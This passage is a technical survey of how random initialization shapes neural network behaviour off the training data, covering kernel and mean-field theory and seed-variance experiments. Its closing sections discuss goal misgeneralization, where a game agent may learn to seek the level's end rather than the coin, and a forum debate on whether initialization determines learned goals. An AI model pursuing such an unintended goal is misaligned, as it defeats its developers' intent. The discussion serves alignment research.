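Now suppose that the training inputs lie in a subspace and that the coordinates of $w$ start as independent Gaussians with variance $s^2$. Split $w$ into $w_\parallel$, in the data span, and $w_\perp$, in the null space. Training leaves $w_\perp$ frozen, and the updates don't depend on it because $w\cdot x_i = w_\parallel\cdot x_i$, so the trained $a$ and $w_\parallel$ remain independent of it. For an input $x$ in the data span and a displacement $z$ in the null space, this gives

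$$f(x+z) = \mathbb E\left[a\,\sigma(w_\parallel\cdot x + g)\right], \qquad g\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\;s^2\lVert z\rVert^2\right).$$

Moving off the data by $z$ has the same effect as blurring the activation function. The amount of blur depends on the length of $z$ and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the seed or the direction of $z$, so initialization still matters through $s$.

The independence relies on the starting weights being Gaussian. If they are uniform, $w_\parallel$ and $w_\perp$ are uncorrelated but generally not independent, and the noise can depend on the direction of $z$.

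For deeper networks the formula is more complicated, but part of the result follows from symmetry. Rotating the null space changes neither the training data nor the distribution of Gaussian first-layer weights. So if the trained function is the same for every seed, it must give the same prediction at $x+z$ for all null-space vectors $z$ of equal length.

### What the blur does to a prediction

For a linear activation, the noise averages to zero and the function is flat along the null space. ReLU networks without biases come close to this. Since $\sigma(u)-\sigma(-u)=u$, the noise also cancels from the difference between the predictions for $x$ and $-x$:

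$$f(x+z)-f(-x+z) = f(x)-f(-x).$$

Only the part of the function that is the same at $x$ and $-x$ changes. For large $\lVert z\rVert$, the prediction approaches

$$f(x+z)\approx \frac{s\lVert z\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\mathbb E[a] + \tfrac12\left[f(x)-f(-x)\right].$$

The two-neuron network in the previous section was trained on $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with targets 1 and $-1$, and raising the second coordinate of an input eventually flipped its label. Suppose an infinitely wide mean-field network is trained on the same data, with half its output weights fixed at 1 and half at $-1$. Training adds 2 to the first weight of every neuron with output weight 1 and subtracts 2 from the first weight of every neuron with output weight $-1$. The trained function is exactly $f(x)=x_1$, so changing the second coordinate cannot flip a label.

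On the same data, the predictions of a very wide network with NTK scaling still depend on the seed. If its starting weights have unit variance, its prediction at $(1,2)$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.43 across seeds, so about 24% of the trained networks put this input in the negative class. The slope along the second coordinate at $(1,0)$ has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at any width. Under mean-field scaling, that standard deviation is about $0.71/\sqrt m$ for $m$ neurons, or 0.007 for 10,000 neurons.

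The flatness in this example comes from the symmetric data. Suppose the only training input is $(1,0)$, with target 1. If half the output weights stay fixed at $+1$ and half at $-1$, then $f(-1,0)=0$ and the prediction at $(1,x_2)$ falls from 1 toward 0.5 as $x_2$ grows. If both layers train, the positive target raises the mean output weight from 0 to about 0.34. Far from the data, the prediction is then roughly $0.5+0.135\,|x_2|$, again for every seed.

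Networks trained from different seeds can therefore agree on a prediction that the data do not support. The training set does not determine the effect of $x_2$, yet all the networks extrapolate in the same way, and a different $s$ would change the slope in the last example. In this limit, the members of an ensemble that varies only the initial weights agree on every input, so the spread of their predictions cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs as it can in a lazy ensemble. Yang and Hu likewise note that a deterministic limit is incompatible with a Bayesian interpretation of random initialization.

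### How much the seed matters at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so some dependence on the seed remains. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated its leading term, a variance proportional to one over the width. They used methods from statistical physics and did not give a rigorous proof.

The calculation was tested with 1,000 tanh networks, each with 256 hidden neurons, trained on a single example. At the training input, the variance of the output across seeds rose at first and then fell to zero as the networks fitted the target. At a second input, whose normalized inner product with the training input was 0.5, the variance rose and stayed above zero. Its final value was lower when the networks learned features more strongly.

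More data can make a finite network deviate further from the limit. In two-layer linear networks trained on orthogonal inputs of equal length, the variance added to the training error grew in proportion to the number of examples divided by the width. The leading-order formula failed once the number of examples was comparable to the width. In practice, training sets usually contain far more examples than a layer has neurons, so we can learn little about practical networks from the formula alone.

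Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At equal training accuracy, wider networks varied less between seeds. Narrow networks also learned more slowly, even after averaging over eight seeds, so finite width changes the average prediction as well as the spread around it.

Larger experiments suggest that ordinary widths can be enough. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of different widths with maximal-update scaling and compared their outputs on individual held-out inputs. The outputs approached those of the widest network as width increased. The width needed for close agreement depended on the task:

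| Task | Training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | Four passes with heavy augmentation | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text | One pass | 4,000 |

On the harder tasks, networks of different widths behaved alike early in training and then began to differ, starting with the narrowest. A single wide network did better than the average of many narrow ones. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the differences went to zero on test images but persisted on the training set even at the largest widths.

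The held-out inputs in these comparisons came from the same source as the training data. The experiments therefore support the claim that the trained function converges as networks widen, but they do not test that claim along directions absent from the training data.

### The initial weights inside a trained network

The learned function can stop depending on the seed even though the weights still depend on it. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) describe the first layer after one large gradient step as the initial matrix plus a rank-one matrix and a small error. The rank-one matrix changes every neuron's weights along the same direction, $\sum_i y_i x_i$. If there are fewer examples than input coordinates, the null-space part of the initial matrix stays unchanged, as it does under any gradient step.

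Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) found a similar structure in hidden layers after many steps in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*. In the infinite-width feature-learning limit, with a fixed batch size and number of steps, a trained hidden matrix is the initial matrix plus a limited number of rank-one terms. These terms depend on the initial matrix because the signals that produce them have passed through it. The theory predicts that most singular values keep their initial distribution while a few grow and separate from the rest. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed this pattern, and those with 256 channels behaved much like those with 2,048.

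A few such terms can change a layer's output substantially while barely changing the weights overall. A hidden matrix with $m$ rows and columns and starting weights of variance $1/m$ has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) of about $\sqrt m$. A rank-one term of norm 1 is enough to change the output substantially, but when $m = 10{,}000$ its norm is only 1% of the matrix's. A small relative change in the weights therefore does not show that a network is lazy.

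Lauditi and colleagues found that the low-rank description fails for ImageNet classifiers and GPT language models, which have many outputs. Training changed the whole distribution of singular values in these networks, not just a few singular values. The exact result for absent directions in a fully connected first layer still holds, because it doesn't depend on the low-rank description.

### The path kernel

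Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved the identity, mentioned earlier, that keeps the form of the lazy formula under gradient flow even when the kernel changes:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i\int_0^T \ell'(f_t(x_i),y_i)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt,$$

where $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Domingos calls the integral of $K_t$ over training the path kernel and writes the correction as a sum of path kernel values, one for each training example. The coefficient of each example is minus the average loss derivative along the path, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$.

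These weights depend on the new input $x$, so the coefficients do too. Domingos acknowledges this difference from an ordinary kernel machine, whose coefficients are the same for every input. For example, suppose the one-neuron linear network $f(x)=v(ax_1+bx_2)$ starts with weights of 0.1 and is trained only on the input $(1,0)$ with target 1. At time 5, its output on the training input has reached 0.996, and the training example's coefficient is 0.18 for a prediction at $(1,0)$ and 0.27 for a prediction at $(0,1)$.

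The same network shows why the identity doesn't predict extrapolation. The kernel between $(0,1)$ and the training input is $ab$, and $b$ stays at 0.1, so with $e$ as the remaining error the correction at $(0,1)$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e\,ab\,dt = b\,(v_\infty - v_0) = 0.09.$$

Added to the initial output of 0.01, this gives the correct value of 0.1. But evaluating the integral requires the final value of $v$, and the prediction can be computed directly from $v$ and $b$. Domingos concludes from the identity that deep networks may only select from features fixed in advance rather than discover new representations. This goes further than the mathematics supports, because the kernel inside the integral changes as the hidden representations change.

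Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that Domingos's formula describes a collection of kernel machines, one for each moment of training, rather than a single machine. They derive a version with fixed coefficients that is exact for training steps of any size. It works for cross-entropy if the model's outputs are the logarithms of its class probabilities, because the derivative of the loss with respect to these outputs depends only on the label. It also requires the same initial output for every input, which they arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel must still be summed over the whole training path.

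Guo and colleagues extend the path-kernel formula to the average output under SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam, with an error proportional to the learning rate. For RMSprop and Adam, the kernel includes the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient, which changes during training. These versions describe more realistic training, but applying them requires even more information about how training proceeded.

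### Regression with the final kernel

Under some conditions, a single kernel is enough even though the network learns features. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, study networks that start from small weights. The kernel is then small too, and it can take its final shape before the loss falls noticeably. If it afterward grows only in overall scale, the growth changes the speed of training but not the result. The trained function is approximately

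$$f(x)\approx K_\infty(x,X)\,K_\infty(X,X)^{-1}y,$$

where $K_\infty$ is the kernel at the end of training. The initial function is absent because it vanishes with the starting weights. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment.

They derived it for linear networks on whitened data, which a linear transformation has made to vary equally in all directions they cover. For two layers, the final kernel is proportional to

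$$x\cdot x' + (\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x'),$$

where $\beta$ is the unit vector along the part of the true weights that lies in the data span. The second term is the learned feature. It is zero for inputs orthogonal to the data, as is the first term's value between such an input and any training input, so regression with this kernel predicts zero there. This agrees with the minimum-norm solution.

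In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel aligned with the labels by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's test predictions well, unlike regression with the initial kernel. Without whitening, the kernel kept changing shape while the loss fell, and the final kernel approximated the network less well, though still much better than the initial one did.

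The approximation can be least accurate away from the training data, where small frozen weights matter most. In the one-neuron network that starts from 0.1, regression with the final kernel, including the initial function, predicts 0.06 at $(0,1)$. The initial kernel predicts 0.505, and the network's actual output is 0.1. The final kernel underestimates the output because the kernel changes shape while the loss is falling. Its value between the training input and $(0,1)$ grows in proportion to $a$, while its value at the training input grows as $a^2$.

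For linear networks with small starting weights, Atanasov and colleagues can write down the final kernel from the data alone, but in that case the minimum-norm rule already gives the prediction. For a nonlinear network, computing $K_\infty(x,X)$ requires the trained network's gradient at the new input $x$, and running the trained network on $x$ already gives the prediction.

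## Random seeds, behavior outside the training data, and arguments about learned goals

Changing only the random seed can greatly change how a network of practical size behaves on inputs unlike its training data, even when its ordinary test scores hardly change. In theory, the seed stops mattering in infinitely wide networks that learn features.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on pairs designed so that shortcuts fail, such as assuming that a sentence implies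 any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both $\beta = 0.2$, $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$, $D = 2$, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% with the first pair and 1.5% with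 the second.

Fitting the model by gradient descent from different starting values of $D$ gave very different forecasts. The growth rate is only $1/D^2$ times as sensitive to $D$ as to $\beta$. If $D$ starts at 10, its gradient is 1% of the gradient for $\beta$, so $D$ stays close to its starting value, much like a frozen component.

They found the same problem in large networks. Across 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

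### Starting weights and data order

A seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When a lazy network fits its targets exactly under the squared loss, only the starting weights of the two can change the final function, as in a linear model.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under one, a string was valid if it had as many opening as closing parentheses; under the other, the parentheses also had to be properly nested. The test strings had equal numbers but improper nesting, so the rules gave different answers. For each choice of architecture and weight decay, Li and colleagues combined five sets of starting weights with three data orders. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on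 held-out strings like those in training. On the test strings, changing either the starting weights or the data order could shift accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, and the two had similar effects overall.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them on a new kind of angle problem. Each fine-tuning problem used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On problems that mixed the two groups, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although their final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band.

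They then crossed the starting weights and data orders of ten of these runs, which gave 100 combinations. The best of the ten original runs scored 41%. Its starting weights averaged only 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other starting weights. Across the ten runs, the original score did not predict either average.

Starting weights and data order also both affect models trained on ordinary text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained language models with a billion parameters on the same text and used a classifier to identify which of three models had written a passage. Its accuracy was 39.9% when only the starting weights differed and 46.1% when the data order differed too; chance accuracy was 33.3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of 300-million-parameter models had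 a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did, with five models in each group. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order has a somewhat larger effect than starting weights on how much each kind of text contributes during training.

Most of these differences are small on familiar text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found very similar training dynamics apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds first converge, then diverge, and later slowly converge again if the models are large enough. Models with different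 seeds agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, as one would expect if the data determine common cases first.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct trace of the initial function in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. They fed random tokens to untrained transformers and found that each seed makes the model strongly favor certain next tokens. In one model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. Enough of this bias remains after long training to identify a model's seed, but it may be too weak to affect any behavior that matters.

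### Frozen weights or diverging paths

A frozen component would make seeds disagree away from the data. So would nonlinear training that amplifies small early differences until the runs settle on different solutions. Several findings favor diverging paths, at least for the largest disagreements:

- Runs with identical starting weights can learn different rules when only the data order changes. An unfinished run can depend on data order even in a linear model, but a frozen component would be the same in both runs.
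- In a linear model, the average of two interpolating solutions is also an interpolating solution. McCoy's 100 copies behave differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that use syntax and those that rely on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss surface.
- *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that for some seeds, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences keeps swinging during training while ordinary accuracy stays steady. A frozen component would not swing.
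- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that seeds split into successes and failures when networks trained on addition face longer problems. In the lazy limit, the predictions for any one input follow a bell curve across seeds. This is weaker evidence, because a bell curve in the outputs can still produce two clusters of accuracy if many test answers flip together.

Training can also create something that resembles a frozen component. Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer transformers in the parentheses experiment judged the test strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on the training strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early and later suppressed it only on familiar strings. With weight decay, every one-layer network counted parentheses. Like a frozen component,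 the first-symbol rule was invisible on the training data and weight decay removed it, but it was not part of the initial function.

The seed can also matter through random features. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed networks with a fixed random first layer and output weights that start at zero, so the initial function is zero. Two such networks can have the same error on ordinary inputs, yet a small shift designed against one network's features can triple its error while hardly affecting the other's.

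A cleaner test would change only the null-space part of the starting weights. In a linear model, a third run could start with the data-span part of run A's starting weights and the null-space part of run B's. Its outputs on the training data would match A's at every step, but it would end at B's final weights. The same swap works in the first layer of a deep network if some input directions are absent from training. With the same data order, every training step is the same as in the original run, so any change in the trained network's behavior comes from the swapped weights.

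An experimenter could add a small vector $v$ to the initial weights of the other layers, chosen to be orthogonal to the initial gradients of all the training outputs. In a lazy network, this changes the output at a new input $x$ by about $\phi(x)\cdot v$, and training preserves the change. If training paths diverge, the change can instead grow until the network follows a different rule. Perturbations of the same size in other directions should sometimes have the same effect.

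There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a deep network. The closest is in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), which varied the size of all the starting weights in a nine-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5% in every case. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged. With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

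But changing the size of the weights does not isolate the frozen component. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs and so cancels the effect of most weights' size. Making those weights 25 times larger hardly changes the initial function, but makes each SGD step 625 times smaller relative to the weights. So the networks with large weights were probably lazier, and may have done badly because they kept their random features.

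### A goal that the training data do not identify

Suppose a neural network learns to play a video game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level. It could learn to go to the coin or to the end of the level, and both goals earn the same reward in training. If the coin is elsewhere in a later test, the network has to do one or the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 training program in AI alignment research, uses this example to argue that the network's behavior in that test depends entirely on its prior, meaning its preference among functions before it sees any data.

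A preference for simple functions does not by itself determine which goal a model learns. Any measure of simplicity that depends only on behavior in training gives both goals the same score. A measure that covers other situations can separate them, but different measures can favor different goals. According to the post, program length is a poor measure for neural networks. A very short program can check whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but this function is hard for networks to learn. If training leaves part of the model unchanged, the starting weights may determine the goal.

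A linear model makes the argument exact. Let one input be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let a second input give the direction of the end of the level in the same way. The program moves right if its output is positive. The two inputs are always equal in training, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. If the coin is to the right and the end is to the left, the output is the coin weight minus the end weight. Gradient descent never changes this difference, so half of all random starts produce a program that goes to the coin and half produce one that goes to the end, even though their training records are identical.

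One reply is that the correction has a bias of its own. Suppose the model represents the end of the level twice as strongly as the coin, so the training input is $(1, 2)$ and the target is 2. Training from zero weights ends at $(0.4, 0.8)$. When the coin is to the right and the end to the left, the input is $(1, -2)$ and the output is $-1.2$, so the program goes to the end. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, about a quarter of the runs still go to the coin. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none do. In kernel models, the kernel determines this bias and usually favors smooth functions. This reply works well when the starting weights are small, but it gives no reason to expect the smoother goal to be the intended one.

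Weight decay weakens the argument further by erasing the initial difference between the weights. In Yang and Park's pretraining, the stated learning rate and weight decay would shrink a weight that receives no gradient to about 14% of its starting value. Models trained from different seeds still generalized very differently, so weights frozen at their initial values are an unlikely explanation. Weight decay doesn't select the intended goal either. In the example above, it makes every run go to the end of the level. In the parentheses experiment, it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting and two-layer networks toward nesting.

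When a network learns features, later layers can change the effect of a frozen weight, so the initial function no longer predicts which goal the network pursues. Agreement between seeds does not prove that the data determined the goal, since very wide networks can agree even when the data do not determine it.

The argument is more convincing when the starting point is a pretrained model. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven pretrained networks with 14 seeds each, and the choice of pretrained network explained 89.9% of the variance in accuracy on the mixed problems. They also trained two low-accuracy networks to imitate a high-accuracy one before and during fine-tuning. Imitating its internal representations raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, while imitating its outputs left it near 7%. The starting point mattered here because of representations that pretraining had built. The task was geometry,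 so these results support the claim about goals only by analogy.

### The forum debate about kernel models

How far the linear example applies to real AI systems depends on how well kernel models describe them, which people have debated on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth defends a nearly linear picture of training. The original lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a random network contains small subnetworks that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone. A stronger popular version holds that the random network already contains a circuit that performs the task, and that training finds it. Wentworth doubts that a random network contains a circuit for recognizing dogs, and proposes that the "tickets" are instead all the functions that the network's linearization around its starting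 weights can compute. Training picks one that fits the data, and Wentworth adds that SGD in effect picks it at random. In a lazy network, though, the starting weights and the data fully determine the choice.

The case for this view is that large networks may train close to the lazy regime. One commenter proposed testing this by solving the linear equations directly and comparing the result with ordinary training. Chizat and colleagues ran experiments close to this test on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training did clearly better. Another commenter cited work on when SGD noise stops affecting which connected low-loss region a network reaches. For small networks on MNIST, the noise can have no effect on the region from the start, but for large image classifiers it stops having an effect only after some training. The starting weights alone therefore do not determine the outcome. A commenter on *Exploring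 the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also doubted that the linear picture applies to the latest language models.

In the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, one side argues that kernel models leave out feature learning, which it considers essential. Hidden neurons in real networks learn to detect useful things such as curves or dogs' noses, which is why pretraining on a related task helps. It would be a strange coincidence if feature learning were useless when a network learns a single task. In a lazy network, the kernel never changes, so earlier training can help only by providing a better initial function. If the new task reversed the sign of every target, that initial function would hurt, even though the same features would still be useful.

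The other side replies that a theory of generalization need not have the same parts as a network. A Bayesian learner only reweights hypotheses and learns no features, but with the right prior it might still predict exactly what trained networks do. Real networks might generalize better than kernel models just because their implicit prior is slightly better.

A diagonal linear network supports part of each position. Suppose it is trained on two inputs, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and starts close to zero, so that it ends near the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. With targets 1 and 0 it learns the coefficients $(1,0,0)$, with targets 0 and 1 it learns $(0,1,0)$, and with both targets equal to 1 it learns $(0,0,1)$. Its predictions on the new input $(1,1,0)$ are 1, 1 and 0. A model with a fixed kernel and a zero initial function would have to predict 2 in the third case, the sum of the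 first two predictions. So no fixed kernel can describe this network, but the rule "choose the smallest $\ell_1$ norm" describes it well without referring to hidden features.

The post also leaves the initial function out of its main formula. The reason given in reply to a reader's question was that the initial function is zero at infinite width for most common initializations. Under NTK scaling, only its average over seeds is zero. Dropping the initial function removes the term through which the seed could determine a goal in a lazy network. The post acknowledges that little about alignment can be concluded from its theory so far, because nobody knows how to express a concept such as deception in terms of a kernel's eigenfunctions.
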